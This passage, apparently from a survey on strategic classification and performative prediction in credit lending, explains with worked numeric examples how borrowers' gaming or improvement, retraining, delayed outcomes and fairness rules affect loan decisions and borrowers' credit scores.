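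They also always try to raise their scores further, whereas a loan applicant can stop at the threshold. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead assumes that people put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability.

Old loan records can't give the lender the knowledge that Kleinberg and Raghavan assume, because of the causal problem that Miller and colleagues identified. To prove that the problem is unavoidable, Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that takes any data, and any measure of how hard each feature is to change, and either produces a rule that leads people to improve or reports that none exists. For example, steady income and low card balances may be related. If steady income is the outcome to improve and people can change only their balances, the machine will produce a rule only if lower balances lead to steadier income.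 If it reports that no rule exists, the influence runs the other way. Repeating this for every related pair would show all the directions of cause and effect, which generally can't be worked out from records of past behaviour. A method that always found good incentives would therefore need to contain that causal knowledge already.

Lenders may still be able to encourage improvement, since Miller and colleagues note that experiments can supply the missing causal knowledge. Their theorem also assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect and that no hidden factor influences two features at once. The second assumption is doubtful in credit, where losing a job can affect almost everything in a person's file. Milli and colleagues assume that reaching better repayment prospects always costs a borrower more. Miller and colleagues show that this assumption contains the same kind of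 causal knowledge when borrowers' responses can change whether they repay.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, allow for a hidden factor. In their loan example, income affects repayment, while education only predicts it, because both depend on a person's social background. They prove that a rule using only causal features can make no errors after people respond. For example, suppose that people with less than €100 a month left after their bills never repay and people with at least €300 always do. For people in between, repayment depends on whether their family would help in an emergency, which the lender can't see. A lender that requires €300 gives everyone in the middle a reason to earn more or spend less, and those who reach €300 are certain to repay. If the loan is worth enough to them, they all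 reach €300, and the lender makes no errors.

Here the strict threshold makes people into reliable borrowers, whereas in the first example it only made them pay to stay where they were. The proof assumes that some level of monthly surplus guarantees repayment, and that everyone in the uncertain middle is willing to make the effort to reach it. But no surplus guarantees repayment, since a borrower can fall ill the month after getting the loan. When these conditions fail, Góis and colleagues find that leaving out education makes the rule more dependable once people respond, but the lender loses information that would have helped it predict. They also argue that borrowers can be better off with a lender that anticipates their responses, because a loan obtained by gaming may harm them later. They test the theory on artificial data.

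Shrivastava and colleagues assume that anyone who reaches a given file becomes as likely to repay as the people who had that file before, so they don't need to sort features into causes and symptoms. This assumption amounts to covariate shift alone. With a single score, the best threshold then lies between the one that ignores responses (650 in the example) and the one that treats them all as gaming (690). They also show that the gaming threshold is the closer of the two to the best one, so a lender that wrongly suspected everyone of gaming would do better than one that expected nobody to respond.

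That conclusion depends on the assumption behind it. In the model, Marta improves whether she pays down her cards with her brother's money or by working extra shifts.

A lender also needs different data when responses change repayment. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that if all responses are gaming and the lender knows how much money or effort they take, it can work out its best rule from records of people's files and repayment before they responded. Otherwise it must predict how people will repay once they have files that few earlier applicants had. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method learns this over several rounds, and can encourage people to move towards files on which the lender has little data. With loans, this would mean lending to some people partly to find out whether they default, which could take a year or more.

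### Rules that borrowers know only in part

Applicants in these models usually see the whole rule, but an American notice gives only a few reasons. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme and colleagues study applicants who must guess a hidden rule from examples of how it treated others. They call the resulting change in the lender's error the "price of opacity" and give a condition under which secrecy makes the lender's decisions worse.

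In the earlier example, the lender has set its threshold at 690 because it expects good applicants to climb to it. If it keeps the number secret and the applicant at 660 guesses 670, she spends €50 and is still refused. If she guesses 710, she gives up at once, because 50 points would cost €250. Either way, the lender loses a customer it wanted. A lender still using 650 has more to gain from secrecy, since applicants who don't know the threshold are less likely to reach it by gaming. Secrecy and a higher threshold both defend against gaming, but a lender that uses them together can lose good applicants.

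Some applicants can guess the rule better than others. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2022), Bechavod and colleagues model applicants who learn about the rule from friends and acquaintances who applied before them. Someone who knows no one with a mortgage is unlikely to learn how a mortgage affects a score. They find that a rule designed to maximize overall improvement can make some groups worse risks than before, because their members put effort into the wrong things. They also find many natural cases in which every group can improve. These groups may respond differently even when they face identical costs, unlike the groups in Hu and colleagues' model.

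Borrowers who know the rule may also misunderstand what would make them more reliable. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* covers the case where people are unsure how features affect one another. A borrower might know that paying down a card earns points but not whether emptying her savings to do it would make her more reliable.

If applicants depend on the lender for information, the lender can influence what they do by choosing what to tell them. Suppose a refused applicant could get the loan through a change that costs her €60 or through one that costs €180 and makes her more likely to repay. The loan is worth €200 to her, so either change is worth making. She will make the cheaper change if the lender mentions both, but the more expensive one if that is the only one it mentions.

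In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020), Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez consider a lender that can use only a limited number of counterfactual explanations and wants the set that benefits it most once people have acted on them. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but adding explanations one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most, provably comes reasonably close. They assume that people with a given file repay at the same rate whether they always had that file or reached it by following advice. The lender's selection is therefore good for borrowers' finances only if the advised changes cause repayment.

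Langenbucher and Bauer worried that companies would choose explanations that make them look good. In these models, lenders have another reason to be selective, which is to get more effort out of applicants. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a decision-maker that reveals some recourse options and withholds others, while applicants can also manipulate their features. It also considers subsidies that make recourse cheaper but leave the cost of manipulation unchanged. As these subsidies approach the full cost of recourse, the burden on both groups and the gap between them fall to zero. In Hu and colleagues' model, subsidies could hurt the people who received them, because the subsidies paid for gaming and the lender raised its standard in response. A lender that wanted to subsidise only recourse would have to distinguish it from manipulation, for example by paying part of an applicant's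 debt directly to the card company.

A lender can also recommend an action without revealing its rule. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris et al., 2022) models this case. The applicant starts with beliefs about what the rule might be and knows how the lender chooses recommendations under each possible rule. She follows a recommendation only if doing so is in her interest, given what she can infer from it about the rule. On average, neither side does worse than it would without recommendations, and the lender may do much better. This result requires the lender to keep to its announced way of choosing recommendations and the applicant to know what that is, which an ordinary refusal letter doesn't tell her.

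### Borrowers who copy one another

Many loan applicants ask what worked for someone else, and few calculate the least costly way to qualify. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) presents a model of lending in which more successful behaviour spreads more. Good borrowers, who would repay as they are, can do nothing or spend resources to look even better. Bad borrowers can fake their information at a low cost or improve at a higher cost. Lenders can be lenient, moderate or strict, and they also copy what has worked for other lenders.

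In the basic version, a moderate lender accepts good borrowers as they are but can't tell a bad borrower who fakes from one who improves. As faking spreads, strict lenders do better, and they accept only good borrowers who have made an effort to look even better. Lenders thus tend to reach the higher threshold of the first example without anyone calculating it, and good borrowers have to make the extra effort. Couto and colleagues find that better detection of faking reduces this effort and can lead bad borrowers to improve. When detection is imperfect, recourse can have a similar effect. If strict lenders offer recourse, the population can also cycle as borrowers improve, lenders relax, faking returns, and lenders become strict again. Lenders that adapt faster do not always do better, because quick retraining can lead to a state in which faking by bad borrowers prevails.

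The model gives each kind of borrower only two choices and treats faking as giving false information, which leaves out subtler tactics such as moving a debt to a brother. Its payoffs are assumptions, so it shows that cycles are possible but doesn't predict them for any actual loan market.

Copying can make gaming less harmful. Couto and colleagues describe an earlier model by Barsotti and colleagues (2022), in which people either work out their own best response or imitate someone else. The more people imitate, the less they harm the lender's accuracy. If a lender facing such borrowers assumed that everyone would respond perfectly, it would set its threshold too high.

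### How many people respond, and at what cost

The theory shows which quantities matter but not how large they are. The €5 and €200 in the example are invented. Milli and colleagues had real credit scores but had to assume how much money or effort it takes to gain a point, and Shrivastava and colleagues tested their method partly on real data with simulated responses added. Measuring these quantities requires experiments in which people have a real reason to change their behaviour. The models are also little help in estimating how many refused applicants would respond at all, since most assume that everyone responds whenever they would gain by it.

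Some evidence goes against that assumption. If everyone responded perfectly to a published threshold of 650, the lender would see no applicants between 610 and 649 and a cluster at exactly 650. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point to a set of FICO scores from 2003, when lenders commonly required 620 for their best loan rates. The scores show no such gap or cluster. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders also used other information and had different thresholds. Many borrowers may also have tried to raise their scores but been unable to control by how much.

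They contrast this with exams in New York high schools, where scores did bunch just above the pass mark. Teachers marked their own schools' exams, so they knew the threshold and could add exactly the points a student needed. The bunching disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. A borrower with a full points table and a simulator is closer to the teachers' position than a borrower whose letter names two reasons, though she still has to find the money.

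Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each applicant aims at a slightly wrong threshold. The lender's best threshold is then less extreme, and the social burden is lower. They also prove that, among a broad class of models of how people respond, the standard assumption of perfect response leads to the rule with the highest burden.

Whether the lender should raise its threshold can depend on how many applicants respond. Suppose the lender wants to refuse 100 applicants who start with scores between 610 and 649, and accept another 100 who start between 650 and 689. If all of them respond, a threshold of 650 leads to 100 wrong acceptances and a threshold of 690 leads to no errors. If only 10 percent in each group respond, a threshold of 650 leads to 10 wrong acceptances, while a threshold of 690 leads to 90 wrong refusals, because most of the good applicants don't raise their scores.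 When both kinds of error cost the lender the same, raising the threshold helps only if more than half of these applicants respond.

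## Theory: what happens when the lender keeps retraining

A lender that doesn't know how many applicants will respond to its rule, or how hard it is for them to do so, can't work out the best rule in advance. It can still publish a rule, wait for the loans to mature and refit the rule to the results. The new rule prompts new responses, and the lender refits again. The rule may eventually stop changing or it may keep changing forever, and even if it stops, it may not be the best rule for the lender.

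Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this problem a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is about. Their framework covers strategic classification but doesn't assume that people calculate a best response. It requires only a rule D(θ), which gives the population a lender will face if it uses a model with parameters θ. People may game the model, improve their creditworthiness or follow a friend's advice. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts recourse as another example of performativity.

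### Stable models and optimal models

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ predicts the record z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on people who have already responded to it:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the population it produces, so retraining on that population leaves it unchanged. To check for stability, the lender compares models on that fixed population. To find the optimum, it has to account for how the population would differ under each model, as it did when it moved its threshold from 650 to 690.

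Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which translates easily into credit. Suppose a lender knows only whether an applicant's card balances are low (x = +1) or high (x = −1). It forecasts a repayment probability of 1/2 + w·x, where w is the weight it puts on balances. The true probability is

1/2 + (m + e·w)·x.

Here m is how informative balances are when the lender ignores them, and e is how much that changes as the weight on balances grows. If a heavier weight leads more people to game, e is negative. If everyone who responds improves fully, e is zero, and one refit gives the right weight no matter how many people lower their balances.

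Suppose m = 0.2 and e = −0.5. At first, 70 percent of people with low balances repay, and 30 percent of people with high balances do. The lender fits a weight of 0.2. After people respond, the repayment rates become 60 and 40 percent, and the next refit gives a weight of 0.1. Each new weight equals m + (e × the old weight). The last column of the table is the average squared gap between forecast and result, counting a repaid loan as 1 and a default as 0.

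| Weight in use | Forecast for low balances | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 65% | 0.2300 |
| 0.15 | 65% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.75% | 0.2313 |
| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |

With its first weight, the lender does no better than if it had forecast 50 percent for everyone. Retraining eventually settles on a weight of m/(1 − e) = 0.133, where forecasts and results agree. But the best weight is m/(1 − 2e) = 0.1, which the lender had after one refit and gave up because 65 percent of people with low balances repaid when it had forecast 60 percent. A heavier weight would have been better if borrowers hadn't responded to it.

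Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, explain the gap with an almost identical model. They split the squared error into two parts, which in the card-balance example are

[1/4 − (m + e·w)²] + (m + e·w − w)².

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even if the lender knew the true probabilities. It shrinks as balances become more informative. The second part is the lender's mistake. Retraining removes the mistake but treats the uncertainty as fixed. At a weight of 0.1, the lender's mistake adds only 0.0025, and because fewer people game, the uncertainty is 0.2275 instead of 0.2322.

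The optimal lender therefore deliberately understates by five percentage points the chances of repaying for people with low balances, including some who never gamed anything. Tsoy and colleagues also consider responses that push the other way. Suppose e is +0.25, perhaps because people who get worse forecasts pay more interest and then default more often. The weight with the lowest squared error is now 0.4. The lender forecasts 10 percent repayment for people with high balances, and 20 percent of them repay, compared with 30 percent when it ignored balances. It predicts better because its forecasts make these people more likely to default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict.

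The example is artificial in that its single weight makes the high-balance group look more reliable whenever gaming makes the low-balance group look less reliable. In the earlier example, by contrast, 400 typical high-balance applicants gamed, and those who stayed in the high-balance group defaulted as often as before.

### How strong a response retraining can absorb

If e were −1, the lender would start with a weight of 0.2 on balances, and gaming would make balances useless for predicting repayment, so the refit would set their weight to 0. Borrowers would then have no reason to game, balances would become informative again, and the next refit would restore the weight of 0.2. The weight would alternate between 0.2 and 0 forever, never reaching the stable value of 0.1.

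Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle:

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the population moves when the lender changes its parameters by one unit. The distance moved is the smallest average change to people's records that would turn the old population into the new one. The smoothness β limits how much a one-unit change in a record can alter the slope of the loss. The curvature γ is how sharply the loss rises around its lowest point. The more sharply it rises, the less a shift in the data moves the best parameters. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero if that number is below 1. In the card-balance example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of e, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1.

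The limit is tight, since Perdomo and colleagues give cases just beyond it where retraining never settles. They also prove that every stable model is close to the optimal one when the population's response is weak. This guarantee weakens as the response gets stronger, and Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, point out that stable and optimal models can in general be far apart.

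A lender can raise the curvature by adding a penalty on large weights, which makes retraining more stable but wastes some information. It could also change its model more gradually. In the alternating example, a lender that moved only halfway from its old weight to the refitted one would go from 0.2 to 0.1 and stay there. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) considers a related choice, whether to deploy each small update immediately or collect more data first, and warns that a lender that deploys updates too quickly may cause shifts that keep its model from settling.

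*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the limit on sensitivity. Even if predictions change features and outcomes in arbitrary ways, the lender can reach a form of stability by picking at random from the models that a suitable learning algorithm has produced. Random selection would be awkward in lending, because two applicants with the same file could get different decisions on the same day, with reasons drawn from different points tables.

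### The GiveMeSomeCredit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested their condition on GiveMeSomeCredit, a public Kaggle dataset. They fitted a logistic regression with ten features to the records of 18,357 people, chosen so that about 45 percent had defaulted. Simulated borrowers could change the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. Age, income and the other features stayed fixed. The changes didn't affect whether borrowers repaid, so every response was gaming. The simulator is now part of WhyNot, an open-source software package.

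Each borrower weighs a lower predicted risk against a cost that rises with the square of the change. As a result, everyone shifts each changeable feature by its weight in the model times a strength parameter ε, in whichever direction lowers the predicted risk. Because everyone shifts by the same amount, the current model still ranks applicants in the same order. It underestimates everyone's risk equally, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest case.

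Perdomo and colleagues ran the simulation at response strengths of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the strength was low but failed to settle when it was too high. In a version with only two features, both of which borrowers could change, retraining settled near the optimum at a strength of 25 and swung back and forth at 100. The swings in accuracy can be small even when borrowers respond strongly. In a run of the full model at a strength of 80, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 70 percent.

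These strengths are hard to relate to real borrowers. The simulation measures features in standard deviations, so if card use had a weight of 0.1, a strength of 1 would move everyone's card use by a tenth of a standard deviation. A strength of 100 would move it by ten standard deviations, which would put most people's card use below zero. The simulation supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether a lender's own applicants respond strongly enough to cause trouble.

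*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) repeats the exercise with a more flexible model and a cruder assumption about how people respond. Those who game the model replace their changeable features with those of someone else chosen at random. With retraining, the model comes to rely less on the features people can change and more on the others, even though nobody tells the lender which features are easy to game.

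### Borrowers who respond slowly

In that simulation, borrowers respond immediately and start again from their original files in every round. Marta took eight months to pay down her cards, and her balances would still have been lower when the lender next changed its rule. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the next population depend on both the current population and the model.

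This kind of memory can stop retraining from settling. Suppose a lender forecasts that its average loss per loan, in hundreds of euros, will equal the last one it saw. A higher forecast leads it to charge more interest, which causes more defaults. If the next loss is 1 + 0.6 × forecast, the forecasts settle at 2.5. If borrowers are also still suffering from the previous round, which adds 0.6 × the previous loss, each loss is 1 plus 1.2 times the one before, and losses grow without limit. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining settles if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the influence of both the model and the previous population. When β and γ are equal, this condition requires ε to be below 1/2, compared with below 1 without memory.

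Slow responses can also help. In the card-balance example, if only half of the remaining response to a weight happens before the next refit, the weights fall from 0.2 to 0.15, then to 0.1375, and approach 0.133 without overshooting. Memory made things worse in the interest-rate example because high losses led to more high losses. Gaming instead works against the lender's weight, so delaying it reduces overshooting.

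A lender could also wait until everyone has responded before it refits. Brown and colleagues compared this with refitting every round, using three copies of the GiveMeSomeCredit population. One copy responded to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. At strengths of 1 and 25, the lender that waited needed fewer refits to settle. But it needed more time at every strength they tried, and at 75 its accuracy also improved much more slowly.

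The three groups started with identical files, so any difference in their outcomes came from when they learned the rule. At a strength of 25, over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group when the lender refitted every round, and 2.09 percent more when it waited. Brown and colleagues had expected waiting to narrow the gap more clearly. The gap closed after about ten rounds, which would take two decades if each round lasted two years, the usual time between refits.

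Finding the optimal model is also difficult because the lender never directly sees how people will eventually respond to the model it has just introduced. In the example where half the response comes in each round, raising the weight by 0.1 makes balances less informative by 0.025 at first and by 0.05 eventually. A lender that treated the first figure as final would estimate e at −0.25 and choose a weight of 0.133 instead of 0.1.

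Izzo and colleagues' method corrects for this by comparing past versions of the model. It estimates the immediate response (here −0.25 per unit of weight) and the share of the previous state that carries over (0.5), and extrapolates to the full response:

−0.25/(1 − 0.5) = −0.5.

The method needs at least twice as many past versions of the model as the model has parameters, if the lender tracks one measure of the population per parameter. A scorecard with eight weights would need at least sixteen versions, or about 32 years of history at one refit every two years. Izzo and colleagues suggest that the lender could estimate fewer responses, because people probably react to a simple summary such as their credit score. This is less likely to hold if the lender publishes its points table, because people can then react to each weight separately.

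*Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (2022) gives methods that reach the optimum when the influence of old models fades by a constant factor each round, and tests them on GiveMeSomeCredit and other data. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, 2025) allows more complicated dynamics and uses opinions and recommender systems as examples.

### Outcomes that arrive late

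So far we have assumed that the lender knows who repaid by the time it refits. Suppose instead that it refits every year but learns a loan's outcome only after two years. Borrowers respond at once, m is still 0.2, and e is still −0.5.

| Year | Loans behind the refit | Weight | Forecast for low balances | Actual repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Made before the explanation | 0.2 | 70% | 60% |
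| 1 | Made before the explanation | 0.2 | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | Made in year 0 | 0.1 | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | Made in year 1 | 0.1 | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | Made in year 2 | 0.15 | 65% | 62.5% |
| 5 | Made in year 3 | 0.15 | 65% | 62.5% |

In year 1 the lender refits and gets the same weight as before, because the borrowers behind that refit had never seen the explanation. A stable model would give the same result, so the lender can't tell from the refit whether borrowers have adapted. By the time the first bad results come in, the lender has made two years of loans at the wrong weight. Refitting every month wouldn't help, because the loans would take just as long to mature. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on monitoring automated risk decisions, likewise treats the wait for outcomes as the time when a change in the link between features and results is most likely to go unnoticed.

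A lender that doesn't want to wait for every loan to finish may use only the loans whose results it already knows, but these are not typical. Suppose it makes 1,000 one-year loans, of which 100 will eventually default. After six months, 50 have defaulted and 100 borrowers have repaid early. Of the 150 loans with a known result, a third are bad. If the lender instead counts every open loan as good, it gets a default rate of 5 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the general rule. If the delay is unrelated to the model or the result, the lender's estimate of accuracy is only out of date, but if what the lender sees depends on either one, the estimate is biased.

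*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a decision-maker updates much faster than people adapt, people lead and the decision-maker follows. People can then no longer treat the rule as fixed, and do best by choosing their behaviour with the next update in mind. In a logistic regression where every response is gaming, both sides prefer this arrangement. This makes sense, because effort spent inflating scores is wasted if the lender will soon correct for any general inflation.

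Lending doesn't fit this result well. The result requires the decision-maker to get fresh data faster than people change, but borrowers can lower a card balance in a month. The model also treats borrowers as a single group that considers how its behavior affects the rule. In lending, one applicant's balances don't change the lender's weights, so she gains by gaming no matter what the others do. Faster adaptation by lenders can also do harm. In Couto and colleagues' model, the share of starting points from which faking came to prevail rose from 30 to 52 percent when lenders adapted five times as fast.

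### Outcomes that never arrive

The lender never sees whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that this can lead retraining as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows, even when applicants don't change their behavior in response to the model. In their example, translated into credit, every applicant would repay, but 90 percent have high balances. The lender's model must subtract as much from the score for a high balance as it adds for a low one. If the lender saw everyone's results, it would put no weight on balances. But once it gives balances any weight, it accepts only people with low balances, sees all of them repay and raises the weight to the maximum.

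Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender set a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying, then choose the model that performs best in the worst case those ranges allow. This keeps the refitted model within a known distance of the stable one. The distance is smaller when the ranges are narrow or the lender refuses fewer people. In their lending simulation, the method came close to retraining with every outcome known. Its weakness is that the lender may not be able to narrow the ranges. Earlier borrowers with similar files can help, but only if the lender can assume a limit on how much a new model changes repayment among people with the same file. If many applicants have gamed the model since then, that limit has to be large, and the ranges stay wide.

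The economy also changes while the lender waits. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study retraining when some of the shift comes from the model and some from outside. The stable model then changes over time, and they work out when repeated retraining can follow it. Outside changes also make borrowers' response harder to measure. In the card-balance example, the lender could estimate e from its first two versions. Balances were worth 0.1 when the weight was 0.2 and 0.15 when the weight was 0.1, so e is −0.5. But if a recession lowers m from 0.2 to 0.15 between the two versions, balances are worth 0.1 both times, and the lender wrongly concludes that borrowers don't respond to its weights.

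## Theory: what a loan decision does to borrowers later

In the models of retraining, the main measure of a rule is how well the lender predicts. But a loan also changes the borrower's credit record, which improves if they repay and suffers if they default. An approval can therefore leave a borrower worse off than a refusal would have.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when this happens. They asked whether lending rules designed to treat groups fairly help the disadvantaged group. Their model doesn't include explanations, but the same arithmetic applies to applicants who get a loan by acting on an explanation.

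### The borrower's break-even point

In the model, an applicant with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x), which rises with the score. Repaying adds c₊ points to the score, and defaulting adds c₋, a negative number. The expected change for someone who gets a loan is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

In their simulation, Liu and colleagues assume that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150. If ρ is her probability of repaying, the expected change is 225ρ − 150, so a loan raises her score on average only if she is more than two-thirds likely to repay. The lender's expected profit has the same form, with the profit on a repaid loan and the loss on a default in place of the points.

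A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a repayment probability of at least 0.8 to break even. If it loses ten times what it earns on a repaid loan, it needs at least 10/11, or about 91 percent. The table gives the lender's profit in units of what it earns on one repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Lender's expected profit if a default costs 4 | Lender's expected profit if a default costs 10 |
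|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| 60% | −15 | −1 | −3.4 |

A borrower with a 70 percent chance of repaying would gain from a loan that neither lender wants to make. Liu and colleagues assume that a lender always needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than a borrower needs to gain, because a default costs the lender the amount it lent and a repayment earns it only interest. Under this assumption, a lender that simply maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. The assumption could fail if a default lowered a borrower's score enough. If a default removed 450 points, borrowers would need a repayment probability of about 86 percent to gain on average, and a lender with a cut-off of 80 percent would approve some borrowers whose scores would fall on average.

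### The outcome curve

To get the effect on a whole group, Liu and colleagues add up the expected changes of everyone who gets a loan:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people the lender approves. Refused applicants add nothing to the sum. Plotting Δμ against the share of the group that gets a loan gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve.

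Here is the curve for an invented group of 100 people, split into five equal bands. The lender approves the bands in order, starting with the safest.

| Share of the group approved | Repayment probability of the last band added | Expected change for that band | Change in the group's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12 |
| 60% | 50% | −37.5 | +4.5 |
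| 80% | 30% | −82.5 | −12 |
| 100% | 10% | −127.5 | −37.5 |

A profit-maximising lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan stops lending at 20 percent. The group's gain would be largest at 40 percent. It falls back to 10.5 points at 44 percent and disappears just past 65 percent.

Liu and colleagues call any rise in the group's mean score improvement and any fall active harm, which here starts just past 65 percent. Relative harm means that the group does worse than it would under profit maximisation, which happens here below 20 percent and above 44 percent. Relative harm can occur without active harm. At 60 percent, for example, the mean score rises by 4.5 points, but it would have risen more under profit maximisation.

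### Three lending rules

Liu and colleagues compare profit maximisation with two rules from fairness research. Under equal approval rates, also called demographic parity, the lender approves the same share of each group. Under equal true positive rates, also called equality of opportunity, the lender approves the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Under either rule, the lender chooses the most profitable approval thresholds that satisfy it. These thresholds usually differ between groups, which may be illegal.

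Suppose group A, the group in the last table, makes up a tenth of all applicants, and group B makes up the rest. In group B, four-fifths of people have a 90 percent chance of repaying, and the remaining fifth have a 70 percent chance. A default costs the lender four times what a repayment earns.

| Rule | Approved in group B | Approved in group A | Change in group A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
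| Profit maximisation | 80% | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal approval rates | 80% | 80% | −12 |
| Equal true positive rates | 80% | about 60% | +4.6 |

Lending to group B is so profitable that the lender keeps lending to 80 percent of that group and raises the share of group A that gets loans to match. Many of the new borrowers in group A then default. If the lender instead equalizes true positive rates, it lends less to group A, because fewer people there would repay.

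The result depends heavily on the groups' sizes. If group A made up 40 percent of applicants, loans to its riskier members would cost the lender too much, so under equal approval rates the lender would approve only 40 percent of each group. Group A's mean score would then rise by 12 points, the largest possible gain, but many good borrowers in group B would no longer get loans. Liu and colleagues prove that either fairness rule can lead to improvement, no change or decline, and that neither rule is always better.

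Requiring equal true positive rates can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. For example, a lender might serve a small disadvantaged group in which 30 percent of people have a 90 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 10 percent chance. The lender approves the 30 percent, who include 79 percent of those who would repay. In a much larger group, 60 percent of people have a 90 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 70 percent chance. The lender approves the 60 percent, who include only 66 percent of those who would repay. The lender can equalise the two rates at the lowest cost by cutting approvals in the small group from 30 to 25 percent.

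Fairness rules do better if the lender underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays. It then lends too little to that group, so a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest aiming directly for the largest rise in the group's mean score while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. In the first example, the lender would approve 40 percent of group A, and each loan to the second band would cost it half the profit on a repaid loan. Unlike the fairness rules, this approach requires the lender to know how loans affect its borrowers.

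### The FICO simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on the same 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003 that Milli and colleagues used, which researchers usually call the FICO data. A person who fell 90 days behind on any account counts as having defaulted. Liu and colleagues compared white and Black borrowers, with Black borrowers as 18 percent of the population, and let repayment rates at the same score differ by race, as they do in the data.

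When a default cost the lender four times what it earned on a repayment, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' mean score, while profit maximisation and equal true positive rates raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three rules lowered the mean score. At that ratio, a profit-maximising lender refuses everyone with less than a 91 percent chance of repaying, including many people who would benefit from a loan. A fairness rule can therefore add many borrowers before it reaches people whose scores would fall on average.

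The simulation uses real scores and repayment rates, but the gain of 75 points, the loss of 150 and the lender's costs are assumptions. The repayment rates describe how people handled any of their accounts, which may differ from how refused applicants would handle a new loan.

### Getting the loan by gaming

Liu and colleagues don't consider gaming, so the following is a derivation from their numbers and not one of their results.

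Take the people just above the threshold of a lender that breaks even at 80 percent. Each has an expected gain of 30 points. The lender then explains its decisions, some refused applicants reach the same scores by gaming, and repayment among those just approved falls from 80 to 60 percent. Their expected change is now

75 × 0.6 − 150 × 0.4 = −15.

The lender, which used to break even on these loans, now loses as much on each as it earns on one repaid loan.

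This average combines people with very different chances of repaying. If half of those just approved are honest and have an 80 percent chance of repaying, the other half, who gamed the rule, must have a 40 percent chance. The honest borrowers still gain 30 points on average, while the gamers lose 60. So gaming first harms the borrowers who do it, and harms honest applicants later, when the lender sees the defaults and tightens its rule. Until then, the lender keeps approving people who are likely to lose from their loans.

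Gaming can make a lender's data much less informative without harming the borrowers who do it. In the earlier card-balance example, gaming by 400 people cut the points for low balances from 45 to 26. Yet those people had a default rate of 20 percent, so they would gain 30 points on average from a loan. With these numbers, gaming harms borrowers only if their real chance of repaying is below two-thirds.

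If Marta has a 60 percent chance of repaying when the lender first refuses her, and she uses her brother's money to get the loan, she can expect to lose 15 points. If extra shifts raise her chance to 80 percent, she can expect to gain 30. The models of strategic classification leave out this difference because they give a loan the same value, such as €200, for everyone who gets it. An applicant who considered the risk of default might decide that gaming to get a loan wasn't worth even a small effort.

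### What a refusal costs

Liu and colleagues also assume in the derivation that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. They acknowledge that a refused application may lower the score, but by much less than a default would. They show how to include this effect by comparing the expected change in score after a loan with the expected change after a refusal.

If a refusal lowered a borrower's score by 5 points, anyone with more than a 64 percent chance of repaying would be better off with a loan, which is close to the original threshold of two-thirds. If it lowered the score by 50 points, the threshold would be 44 percent. A gamer with a 60 percent chance of repaying would still expect to lose 15 points from the loan, but she would lose 50 if refused.

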